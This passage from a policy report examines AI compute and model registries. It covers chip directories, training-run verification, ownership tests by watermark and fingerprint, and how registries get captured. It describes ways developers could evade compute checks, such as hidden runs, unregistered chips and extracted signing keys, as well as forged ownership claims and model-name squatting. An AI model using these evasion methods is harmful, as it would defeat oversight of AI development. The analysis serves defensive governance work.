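Splitting a run doesn't work as a legal loophole, because the EU counts all computing meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and California also counts later modifications. So Tarnfield would have to conceal that the runs belonged together. Lying about utilisation is simpler. A figure of 12% could just mean poor engineering, but 1.2% would mean that Tarnfield had bought 100,000 chips and left them almost idle.

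### A directory of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that would let governments check whether large training runs, including each other's, follow the rules. (Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) Part of the system is a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training at the time, so inspectors could count the chips there. Each holder would then be responsible for the chips until it passed them on. The directory would list the final buyer beside each chip's unique number, and owners would report resales and damaged chips.

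*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar duty for manufacturers. They would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body, and auditors would make surprise visits.

Unlike the training-data declaration, a chip directory can be cross-checked, because both the buyer and the seller know about every sale. If a manufacturer reports selling 100,000 chips to Tarnfield and Tarnfield lists 60,000, the registry's operators can ask where the other 40,000 went. Tarnfield could get around this by buying through shell companies or colluding with the manufacturer. Shavit therefore wanted inspectors to pick chips from the directory at random and ask their owners to show them.

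### Tying an entry to a physical chip

Certificates and model files are digital, so a log entry can identify them exactly by their hashes. A chip can't be hashed, and although an entry can give its serial number, a counterfeiter can print the same number on something else.

A better method is to use a signing key built into each chip, as in hardware attestation, and put the matching public key in the directory. A checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it. A valid signature shows that something holding the key answered, but not where the chip is, who is using it or what for, so somebody has to attest to those facts separately.

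A chip's reply time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a challenge and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip that signed is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Signals in cables travel more slowly and take detours, so the real distance is usually much shorter, and a congested network can make an honest owner's chip look too far away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. However, someone who has extracted the chip's signing key can answer from an ordinary computer in Singapore while the chip works somewhere else.

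TechSpot reported in 2025 that this method could correctly identify which country a chip was in, and that the US export control agency had no information on where exported chips were. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, mentions a demonstration on H100 chips.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced chips to China. It would require exporters to adopt a security mechanism, such as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office expects the export agency to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The choice of mechanism matters a great deal because an attestation relies only on the owner's word.

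The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the requirements, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to MIT Technology Review, whose reporting appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

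Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not create a directory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee approved in March allows, but doesn't require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported chip. The audits need only be "periodic", so an owner could know when to expect them and move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but both points rest on the bill's wording. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

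Foster also plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. This would be the closest equivalent for compute to a browser's refusal of an unlogged certificate, since an unregistered chip would be much less useful to its owner. The Chip Security Act would apply to exports, so it would not cover Tarnfield's domestic chips.

### A list of data centres

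President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could in theory reach 10²⁰ operations a second. Tarnfield's 100,000 chips reach exactly that speed. But the order applied only to machines in a single data centre, so a company with 60,000 such chips in each of two towns did not have to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

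A newer American rule closes that gap for a different purpose. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single site or to "linked" sites whose operators network them to work as one. The limit is 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. One of Tarnfield's chips scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is 750 such chips.

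This is an export control and creates no public list, but to comply, operators must know how much computing they supply, which sites work together, and who owns each large customer. A data-centre registry would need much the same information, plus each site's address and power supply.

Outsiders can check some information about compute without anyone's permission, because a large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the capacity of the biggest sites from evidence such as satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Analysts can count the cooling units on a roof, work out how much heat the units can remove, and infer how much electricity the machines use.

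The errors grow at each step from power to chip count to computing speed to training run. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. If analysts misjudge the power by 20%, their chip count will be off by 20,000. If they mistake one generation of chips for the next, their estimate of computing speed may be off by nearly a factor of two. A photograph also doesn't show how heavily the chips were used or what they were working on.

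Such an estimate does give a ceiling. At full speed, Tarnfield's site could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A satellite image would disprove a claim that Tarnfield owned only 5,000 chips, but it could not show whether 64,000 of its 100,000 chips were used all winter to answer customers' questions. Electricity bills and customer records would be better evidence, but regulators would need legal powers to see them.

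### A record of training runs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two kinds of record that a data centre's operator could keep. A low-detail record would list each job's size, the model involved, and whether the job trained or ran that model. The operator could probably fake this record, because nobody would repeat the work to check it. A detailed record would contain a *training transcript*, which includes everything needed to repeat a run, such as the data, the settings, the random starting point and copies of the model saved during training.

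An operator could still leave a run out of a detailed record, and Shavit's scheme is mainly an attempt to prevent that. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip's built-in software pauses at random moments and stores a hash of the part of the model then in memory.
2. Tarnfield keeps a transcript of every run and gives inspectors the hashes.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
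4. For each hash, Tarnfield must produce a transcript of the run it came from. To test it, the two sides repeat short stretches of the training on machines that both trust and that have no outside connection, so the inspectors never see the data.

Inspectors don't need to visit every chip. If chips store a hash once every ten days on average, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance of storing at least one. Suppose Tarnfield uses a fraction *q* of its chips for a hidden run and inspectors check *n* chips. The chance of finding at least one trace is then about

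1 − (1 − 0.95*q*)ⁿ

If 10,000 of Tarnfield's 100,000 chips are on the hidden run, 24 inspections give a 91% chance of detecting it. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280, could monitor ten million chips for runs of 10²⁵ operations if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips in the world, so the estimate goes out of date quickly.

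Shavit also proposed a way to detect developers splitting one training run into several. Every run would have to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed. Inspectors could then tell if a developer presented the second month of training as a new run, because it would start from a half-trained model. To stop developers from inventing a transcript afterwards, the chip would store a hash of the planned data and settings before training began. This is difficult for reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts produce the data during training.

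The scheme is still a proposal, and when Shavit wrote, nobody had a provably secure way to tell a true transcript from a clever fake. Many AI chips also do unrelated work such as climate modelling, which the built-in software can't reliably distinguish from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, so the guarantee would cover only chips whose owners had agreed to monitoring.

Older chips leave another gap. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, many without the necessary security features. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware in one run. Suppose Tarnfield trains on 36,000 registered chips, whose total stays just under 10²⁶ operations, and adds 10,000 unregistered older chips that each perform 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶, even though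 every entry in the directory is accurate.

The same paper argues that a registry would be especially useful against developers who spread training over many small sites, because training this way is less efficient and so takes more chips in total. It also argues that location checks on enough chips would rule out such training. That seems too strong, because the checks would show a regulator that Tarnfield has chips in twelve towns, but not whether those chips are training one model together or a separate model in each town.

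### Keeping the entries secret

Companies and governments have good reasons not to publish this information. Rivals can use a run's size and dates to work out how much a developer is spending and when to expect its next model. A list of sites with their capacities would also help spies and saboteurs, and some of those sites are used for military work.

A registry could keep the entries private and publish only the log's checkpoints. Each field of an entry would have its own salted hash, so Tarnfield could show the number of chips to one official and the address to another. The checkpoints would still reveal how many entries the log contains. If each chip had its own entry, 100,000 new entries in a week would reveal a very large purchase. To hide this, the operator could record each delivery as one entry, or add dummy entries at a steady rate.

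In the mid-2010s, the web's engineers tried to keep sensitive domain names out of the certificate logs and gave up. Under one proposal, a CA would have logged a certificate for secret-product.example.com as ?.example.com. But a false certificate for login.example.com would have looked the same in the log. Andrew Ayer found Symantec's test certificates by searching for suspicious words, a search that would not have worked if the names were hidden. Chrome never accepted entries with hidden names, and the proposal never became a standard. Companies can still keep names out of the logs by using one certificate for a whole domain, or by switching off the logging check for chosen internal sites on computers they manage.

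A fully secret compute registry would have the same weakness. The registry could instead show each field to someone who can check it against their own records. The chip manufacturer would see how many of its chips Tarnfield had declared, the electricity supplier would see the declared power use, and a cloud company would see the runs that customers said they had carried out on its machines. Each already knows roughly what the answer should be, so Tarnfield would reveal little by letting them check.

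Military sites would probably be entirely exempt, so chips could be hidden by moving them there. The directory could still record how many chips went to exempt sites and whether they came back, without naming the sites.

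## What happens when someone registers a model or dataset they do not own?

Chip makers, electricity suppliers and cloud companies hold records that could contradict a false compute report, but often no third party holds similar records of who made a model. If two developers register the same model, the log includes both entries and both inclusion proofs are valid, so the registry needs some other way to decide between them.

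### Five kinds of false claim

| False claim | Example in the invented registry | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a copy before its maker does | A customer with early access registers Tarn-4 ahead of Tarnfield | The leak of a Mistral model, 2024 |
| Taking over a name | A stranger registers models under the name of a developer that has closed down | A test on abandoned Hugging Face names, 2025 |
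| Presenting a derived model as original | Pallister retrains Finch-2 a little and registers it as its own work | Llama3-V, 2024 |
| Accusing an independent developer of copying | Pallister says that Hesterby's Kestrel-8 is a copy of Moth | None proved; an accusation against Huawei, 2025, remains in dispute |
| Claiming other people's data | A stranger registers Marlowe Press's novels as their own dataset | A royalty fraud on YouTube, 2017 to 2021 |

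In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, which an employee of an early customer had leaked. The user did not claim to have made it. But Mistral had not published the model, so if a registry had existed and the user had signed an entry, it would have come before any entry from Mistral.

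It is easier to steal a model's name than the model itself. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name, and when an author deleted an account, someone else could register the account name. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still offered models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered the abandoned names, put their own files at the old addresses, and ran their code in both companies' clouds.

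Users are unlikely to notice such a swap. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how open-source projects load models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Projects referred to 3,757 of the 16,977 flagged models, and none of the recurring code patterns around them checked where the model had come from. Checking a model's files against the signed hashes in a release entry would expose the swap.

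In May 2024, a team including two Stanford students released Llama3-V. It had the same structure as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University, and much of the same code with the variables renamed. The strongest evidence of copying was that both models could read ancient Chinese characters from a collection of bamboo strips, and made the same mistakes. The MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled those characters itself and had never published the data. The students apologised and withdrew their model. MiniCPM-Llama3-V was itself openly built on Meta's Llama 3, so a registry can't treat every resemblance as theft.

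In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of not training its Pangu Pro MoE model from scratch. The evidence was statistical: the group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the model's weights and those in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei denied the accusation, and neither side could take the dispute to a judge with access to both companies' training records.

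YouTube's Content ID system is a registry to which approved rights holders submit reference copies of recordings. It compares uploaded videos with these copies and lets whoever submitted a copy collect the advertising revenue from any match. Two men in the United States looked for songs whose owners weren't collecting this money and claimed more than 50,000 of them. They received about $23 million before prosecutors charged them in 2021, and one was sentenced to nearly six years in prison.

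### What a date in the log settles

Suppose Pallister downloads Tarn-4 in April, changes one number in one file and registers the result as its own. The other 47 hashes still match entry 3, so a simple comparison exposes the copy. If Pallister instead trains the model a little further, the hashes of all the weight files change. The registry then has to find out whether one model came from the other before it matters whose entry is older.

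Developers have two ways to test whether a registered model is a copy of their own. A *watermark* is a peculiarity that the owner trains into the model, usually a set of wrong answers to secret inputs known as the *trigger set*. A *fingerprint* is a peculiarity that the owner finds in the finished model's answers or weights. A suspect model that shares either kind of peculiarity is probably a copy.

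*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) sets out dispute rules for a model that customers use over the internet. The system deliberately gives wrong answers to a tiny share of each customer's requests, typically under 0.5%. A customer who trains a copy on the answers also copies the mistakes, which identify the copier because each customer gets different ones. The owner publishes a hash of the model on a public board that records dates, and later a hash of each customer's trigger set, the secret inputs that received wrong answers. A judge sends those inputs to the suspect model. If it repeats enough of the mistakes, the judge treats it as a copy, unless its developer hands over the original and the board shows that its hash is older.

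These rules defeat a watermark forged later. Pallister could search Tarn-4 for inputs that the model happens to get wrong and present them as its own watermark. But that claim would date from April, and Tarnfield's model dates from 3 March, so the judge could reject the claim on the dates alone.

The rules fail developers who never registered, because only someone who has already published a hash can contest a verdict. An entry proves that its signer had the files by a certain date, but not that the signer made them. On the day an AI registry opened, a squatter could register thousands of open models before their developers had heard of the registry. The operator could prevent much of this by importing existing models from the hosting sites with their original upload dates, and by accepting other evidence of age, such as archived copies. Developers could log a salted hash of an unpublished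 model as soon as training ends, before any customer receives the files. Mistral could have protected its leaked model this way.

### A false claim prepared in advance

Dates also fail if the accuser prepares the claim before the victim's model exists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed how. They describe a dispute between an *accuser*, a *suspect* and a *judge*, who makes four checks:

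1. The accuser's model gives the registered answers to enough of the trigger set.
2. The suspect's model does so too.
3. The hash that the accuser published matches the model and trigger set it now presents.
4. The accuser's entry is older than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

Suppose Pallister's Moth and Hesterby's Kestrel-8 both classify photographs. Before registering Moth on 11 March, Pallister trains several other models on pictures like those any competitor would use. It then slightly alters the pixels of 100 photographs until all of its models make the same mistakes, such as calling a cat a truck, although a person still sees a cat. It registers the altered pictures as Moth's trigger set. Hesterby trains Kestrel-8 without ever seeing Moth and registers it on 20 March. Kestrel-8 makes many of the same mistakes because it learned from similar pictures. All four checks succeed,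 and Moth's earlier date counts against Hesterby, even though Hesterby copied nothing.

Engineers call such pictures *transferable adversarial examples*, because pictures that fool one model often fool others. An honest accuser would have chosen a trigger set that independent models get right. The judge can't tell from the log which kind Pallister registered, because the log records the pictures but not how Pallister chose them.

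Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes for resolving ownership (11 watermarks and five fingerprints) and found that all of them follow this general procedure. They attacked six of the schemes. In the hardest version of one experiment, the accuser and the suspect trained models of different designs on separate halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

The outcome depends on the *threshold*, the score above which the judge calls a model stolen. A judge can base it on the scores of known copies, which in most schemes makes false claims harder but lets a thief avoid detection by altering the copy. It is more practical to set the threshold halfway between the scores of known copies and those of independent models.

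| Scheme | Kind | Halfway threshold (%) | Threshold from known copies (%) | Innocent model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Watermark | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE | Watermark | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Li | Watermark | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | Watermark | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Lukas | Fingerprint | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset Inference | Fingerprint | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

For every scheme except Dataset Inference, the score is the share of the trigger set on which the innocent model gave the registered wrong answer. Dataset Inference's score measures a statistical difference. At the halfway threshold, the judge would have ruled against the innocent developer under every scheme. At the threshold set from known copies, the judge would have cleared the developer only under Li and DAWN.

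The attack also worked on Amazon's commercial Rekognition service, which detects facial features. Liu and colleagues prepared a trigger set using a public collection of celebrity photographs, without knowing the service's design or training data. Amazon's model scored about 68% under five of the schemes and 99.9% under Dataset Inference, above both thresholds in every case. Preparing the pictures took between 9 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the training of the helper models. On CIFAR-10, even an accuser whose own model was 75% accurate could claim one that was 86% accurate.

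This is consistent with the odds that Szyller and colleagues calculated for DAWN. They found that for a model with 256 possible answers, a random trigger set of 70 inputs would match by accident less than once in 2⁶⁴ attempts, even if the judge tolerated 80% errors. Honest accusers will therefore rarely be wrong by accident, but the calculation doesn't cover Pallister, which didn't choose its pictures at random.

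All of these experiments used image classifiers, and the accuser needed data resembling the victim's, so a model trained on rare private data might be safe. But the attack becomes easier if nobody enforces dates, because the accuser can then adjust the pictures directly against the finished model. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a registered date.

A suspect can defend against a false claim by training its model to resist altered pictures, which cut the innocent model's score from 94.3% to 32.5%. But training took 3 to 30 times longer, the model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and the remaining score would still exceed the halfway threshold for the Adi scheme. The judge can also train some independent models and reject any trigger set that marks them all as stolen. The judge would have to limit the number of claims, because an accuser who files many could learn how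 those models behave and work around them.

Fingerprints allow a better solution, because the owner doesn't have to build anything into the model. Developers would register only the model's hash, and the judge would generate the test when a dispute arises. Pallister would then have no trigger set to prepare. It could still try to tamper with Moth itself, so the judge would also have to check the test on independent models.

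### Newer tests and the registrar they assume

Researchers have since designed tests with lying accusers in mind, mostly by restricting what the accuser can choose.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FIT-Print* that older fingerprints are vulnerable because they test only whether two models behave alike. An accuser can make an independent model look like a copy by using very easy pictures, which every good model classifies correctly and with confidence. FIT-Print instead adjusts the inputs until the owner's model produces a particular pattern of 256 bits, such as a small logo, which the owner registers together with the model and the inputs. A suspect counts as a copy if it gets no more than 80 of the 256 bits wrong. Random output would do that less than once in a billion attempts.

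FIT-Print recognised all 48 reused models in the main experiment and raised no false alarm in 144 tests on independent ones. Shao and colleagues also tried to forge fingerprints that would transfer to independent models, and failed. But they have not proved that a more skilled forger would also fail, and the one-in-a-billion figure does not cover deliberate forgery.

In *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the accuser chooses almost nothing. A registration authority draws a secret key and picks some texts, and the owner trains the model to recover these texts from a scrambled form that depends on the key. In a dispute, only the judge can send the scrambled texts to the suspect. iSeal had a 100% success rate on 12 language models, even when a thief edited the model's answers. It has two drawbacks for a registry. The owner has to train this fingerprint into the model before release, which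 lowered one model's score on a standard language test from 64% to 55%. A thief who controls the service could also refuse requests that look like gibberish.

*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PROSE, a method that tests ownership with ordinary questions, so the requests do not look suspicious. The owner trains the model to phrase its conclusions on one subject, such as medical diagnosis, according to secret patterns of meaning that survive rewording. The test uses 100 questions and counts how often the patterns appear, with a threshold of 22. It succeeded in all 57 combinations of model and condition. However, PROSE is a defence against thieves and has no registrar. The owner keeps the patterns and estimates how often they occur naturally. A dishonest owner could pick a common pattern and understate its frequency, so a judge would have to repeat the estimate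 on other developers' models.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) calculates a model's fingerprint from its weights alone, without any inputs. The fingerprint is a set of numbers that stay the same if a thief only rearranges the weights and change little with further training. The method was right 99.6% of the time on a benchmark of 65 models, though that figure is probably a little high because the same benchmark helped to set the threshold. It missed a model that had absorbed only a small share of another model's weights.

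Their experiments also show that a test of a model's internals can be manipulated if it depends on inputs. An earlier method, HuRef, rated Llama2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B as 28% similar. After a program searched for input text that would raise the rating, it rose to 95%, although neither model had changed.

| Test | What the judge needs | Role of the registrar |
|---|---|---|
| FIT-Print | Access to the suspect's answers | Stores the model, inputs and pattern with a date |
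| iSeal | Access to the suspect's answers | Issues the key and the test texts and keeps them secret |
| PROSE | Access to the suspect's answers | None |
| SELF | Temporary access to both models' weights | None specified, but a trusted third party compares the weights |

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the registrar they rely on does not exist, and suggest that a patent office or an AI regulator could fill the role. SELF seems the best fit for serious disputes, because an accuser has no inputs to manipulate and the owner does not need to have planned for a dispute before release. The drawback is that a company like Ostrel, which never releases its weights, would have to show them to a judge if a rival accused it. Companies will agree to that only if they trust whoever appoints the judge.

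### What a 1% error rate means across two million models

Suppose Tarnfield tests all two million or so models on Hugging Face for copies of Tarn-4, and the test wrongly flags 1% of independent models, or about 20,000. If there are 100 real copies and the test finds them all, only about 0.5% of the roughly 20,100 flagged models are copies.

The older tests were far worse. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, five of them wrongly flagged between 4.0% and 39.6% of independent models, which would mean between 80,000 and almost 800,000 false accusations. PROSE sets its threshold so that at most one model in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, which would still allow 2,000. FIT-Print raised no false alarms in 144 tests. That is encouraging, but 144 tests are too few to settle the matter, since a test that was wrong 2% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result.

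The same 1% test is useful if Tarnfield already has reasons for suspicion. Suppose release dates, odd shared mistakes or a tip from a former employee have narrowed the field to ten models, exactly one of which is a copy. The test flags the copy and an average of 0.09 other models, so an accusation is right about 92% of the time. A registry should therefore require an accuser to name a suspect and give other evidence first, and should refuse to act on lists produced by scanning every model.

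Even a correct match doesn't show wrongdoing, because many models on Hugging Face are variants that the original's licence allows, and a good test will flag them too. If developers have to name the models they built on, the judge can tell declared variants from concealed ones. Some developers will leave the field blank to avoid licence terms, but they will then have made a signed, dated false statement.

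### Rules for disputes

*Registration should count only as evidence of ownership.* An entry would show who claimed a model and when, and anyone could rebut it with better evidence. American copyright law is similar: a certificate obtained within five years of publication is initial proof that a copyright is valid, but a defendant can still challenge it. The objection is that businesses will treat an entry as proof of ownership anyway. Content ID did not decide who owned a song, but it paid the claimant, which had much the same effect on the real musicians. The registry could forbid hosting sites to remove a model solely because someone else has an earlier entry, but it could enforce this only on sites that had agreed to its rules.

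*New claims should face a challenge period.* For perhaps 60 days, others could file objections and nobody could use the entry against another developer, although the registrant could release the model at once. But the people with the most to lose may not be watching. The YouTube fraud succeeded because the owners weren't paying attention, and it lasted about four years, so a 60-day window would have closed long before they noticed.

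The lack of a challenge is also weak evidence that a claim is right. In the first half of 2021, YouTube processed about 722 million Content ID claims. Uploaders disputed only 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. Most of the undisputed claims were probably correct, but nobody examined them. When the challenge period ends, the claimant should therefore be able to start a dispute, but anyone should still be able to contest the entry later.

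*A registry should penalize false claims made in bad faith.* American law already makes people liable if they knowingly misrepresent that online material infringes copyright. In 2019, YouTube used this law to sue a man who had sent false complaints to extort money from video makers, and he agreed to pay $25,000. An AI registry could require a deposit with each accusation and bar repeat offenders.

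Proving bad faith is difficult, though. If a trigger set also marks the judge's own independent models as stolen, the accuser may have rigged it or may have honestly used a poor test. Dataset Inference gave independent models scores as high as 90% with honest trigger sets. A failed control test should therefore be enough to dismiss the claim but not to punish the claimant. Deposits are also a greater burden for a student whose model a large company has copied than for the company. The judge could waive them for small developers, but fraudsters could then pose as small developers unless the registry checked identities.

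*The operator should record the outcome of a dispute in a new entry and keep the original.* When the judge rejects Pallister's claim to Kestrel-8, the operator would add an entry with the decision. Hesterby could later prove that it had been cleared, and other developers could see that Pallister had made a rejected claim before. But the log would permanently and publicly name Hesterby as an alleged thief, and some customers would read the accusation without the decision. The operator could reduce the harm by logging only a salted hash of each accusation and publishing the text together with the judge's finding.

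The rule also makes entries harder to check. The inclusion proof for a discredited entry remains valid forever, so software that checks only the proof would go on accepting the entry. The software would also have to query the registry for the entry's current status, so customers could no longer check everything offline or keep their choice of model private. If every customer instead downloaded a signed list of all discredited entries once a day, the registry would not learn which model a customer uses, but a customer could still accept a bad entry for up to a day after the decision.

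## Who controls the registry, and how could it be captured?

*Registry capture* means that a party the registry should constrain, or one interest group at the expense of the others, controls the registry's rules, operation or enforcement. This can happen without any forged entries. Hesterby, for example, can clear its name in a dispute over Kestrel-8 only if the judge is impartial, the operator records the verdict and the rules allow a defence. If Pallister had a say in choosing the judge, Hesterby would probably lose, even though the log would work exactly as before and every proof would still verify.

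| Decision | What a captor could do with it | Case that shows the power |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter records | Shut out a rival | A failure of Google's logs stopped another CA's work in 2018 |
| Who runs the log | Neglect it, stall it or close it | Lawsuits paralysed Africa's registry of internet addresses |
| Who decides the consequences | Punish a competitor or spare a friend | Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust in 2024 |
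| Who writes the rules | Leave out the check that would catch it | Certificate sellers backed an EU law that limits browsers' checks |

Nobody has proved capture in any of these cases, and Google had reasonable grounds for what it did in two of them. The cases still show how much an unscrupulous party could do from the same position.

### When every certificate needed a Google log

At first, Chrome accepted a certificate only if at least one promise to publish it came from a log that Google ran. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, traces the rule to a shortage of other operators in the early years. A promise doesn't prove that a log has published the certificate, so Google wanted one from a log it controlled.

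This made every CA dependent on Google's logs. A commenter in *Security Research*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, called them a single point of failure and recalled that an outage at Google's logs on 30 November 2018 also brought down Let's Encrypt. Google gained nothing from the outage, but a less scrupulous owner of a compulsory log could shut out a particular CA by answering its requests slowly, and outsiders would struggle to tell malice from a technical fault.

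*Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the end of the rule for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. Logs had become more reliable, and Chrome could now audit promises from any operator and react quickly when a log failed. Certificates have since needed promises from at least two different operators, in case one has an accident or gives up. Google also had to switch off the logging check in older versions of Chrome, because they would have rejected certificates that followed the new rule.

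CAs kept following Chrome's rule after it ended. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, counted the log promises (SCTs) in newly issued certificates and found that Let's Encrypt was apparently the only CA to spread them evenly across the available logs. The others mostly used logs from Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Google's own CA replied that its submission software still needed updating to drop the requirement, four years after Chrome had dropped it. If an AI registry makes one operator compulsory "for now", developers' software will probably go on favouring that operator for years.

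### Eight operators, and a registry stuck in court

In spring 2025 only six organisations ran logs for the web, because browsers set demanding standards for accuracy and uptime. Cloudflare, one of the six, warned that losing one or two logs would be enough to destabilise the system. CAs would have to send all new certificates to the remaining logs, and the extra load could bring those down too.

Cheaper log designs have since let in some smaller operators. Acer (2025) ended an October 2025 talk for Chrome's team, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, by thanking eight organisations, apparently the log operators at the time: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. Five of them (DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia) are also CAs, whose mistakes the logs are meant to expose.

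The two-operator rule doesn't fully deal with this. Valsorda found that DigiCert's and Sectigo's certificates each carry promises from the company's own logs and from Google's. Both companies comply, but DigiCert would need only one outside accomplice to hide a certificate. The choice of operators can also shrink without warning. On 7 November 2025, Stradling (2025) pointed out in *Call for 2027 Log Shards* that the only 2027 logs ready for use on Apple's list belonged to his employer, Sectigo.

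The people who run a registry can also lose control of it while its records stay intact. AFRINIC, a company in Mauritius, allocates internet addresses to networks across Africa. It tried to expel one of its members, Cloud Innovation, and take back its addresses. According to Techweez (2023), Cloud Innovation won an injunction that restored its membership and addresses, then sued for damages, and up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts was frozen as a result of the case. In 2023 Cloud Innovation persuaded the Supreme Court of Mauritius to appoint a receiver, an official who takes charge of a company in difficulty, whose tasks included organising the election of a new board.

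That took two more years. ISPA, a South African association of internet providers, describes the first attempt, in June 2025, in *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025). Several parties complained to the police about voting fraud, and the receiver annulled the election. Members elected a board in September. By then Cloud Innovation had petitioned the court to dissolve AFRINIC. In March 2026, AFRINIC told its members that the company was also trying to stop it from allocating addresses and had objected to a committee that would review the bylaws.

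AFRINIC's board still needed the receiver's consent when it chose a new chief executive in August 2026 (Domain Brief, *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer*, 2026). *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) describes a November dispute over whether Cloud Innovation is a member. The company relies on a June 2025 court order to add it to the register, while the receiver wants its name removed. The petition to dissolve AFRINIC returns to court in 2027 (CircleID, *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*).

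Cloud Innovation can reasonably say that it was defending its property, and the court has sided with it more than once. But the other members spent at least two years without a board they had elected. Any registry whose decisions can make an asset worthless will attract lawsuits like these. If an AI registry rejected Tarnfield's entry and customers then refused Tarn-4, Tarnfield could sue, and it could afford far more lawyers than the registry. A law could protect the registry from damages for good-faith decisions and keep it running during a lawsuit, but it would also make it harder for Hesterby to sue a registry that Pallister had captured.

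### Entrust and the power to punish

On 27 June 2024, Chrome's security team announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a CA that had served the public for more than twenty years. The team cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises of improvement and a lack of measurable progress, but didn't mention a break-in or a forged certificate. Chrome requires a CA's value to users to exceed the risk of trusting it.

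The logs let Chrome penalize Entrust more mildly than browser makers had penalized DigiNotar and Symantec. Chrome uses the date on a log's promise to tell when a CA issued a certificate, so Entrust could not escape the deadline by backdating certificates. Certificates with promises dated up to 11 November 2024 kept working until they expired, and site owners had more than four months to find another CA.

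Entrust's chief executive replied within days. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) called the decision disappointing and blamed the recent errors on a misreading of the industry's rules. He described the further errors made in trying to fix them as "non-security related". But he admitted that Entrust had let customers delay replacing faulty certificates when the rules required it to revoke them within five days, and that some of these incidents might not have happened if Entrust had fully kept earlier commitments. The company had since reorganised its compliance staff and set up boards to review changes.

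The two sides therefore agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether many small failures justified the loss of a business. Google alone decided that question for Chrome. Google also runs a CA that competes with Entrust. In the discussion of log lists that DeBlasio opened in 2026, a member of that CA's staff wrote that it and the Chrome team operate independently. Mozilla, which has no CA, also withdrew its trust from Entrust later in 2024, which makes a commercial motive less likely. Still, Entrust's only protection against such a motive was Google's good conduct.

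### Article 45 and the power to write the rules

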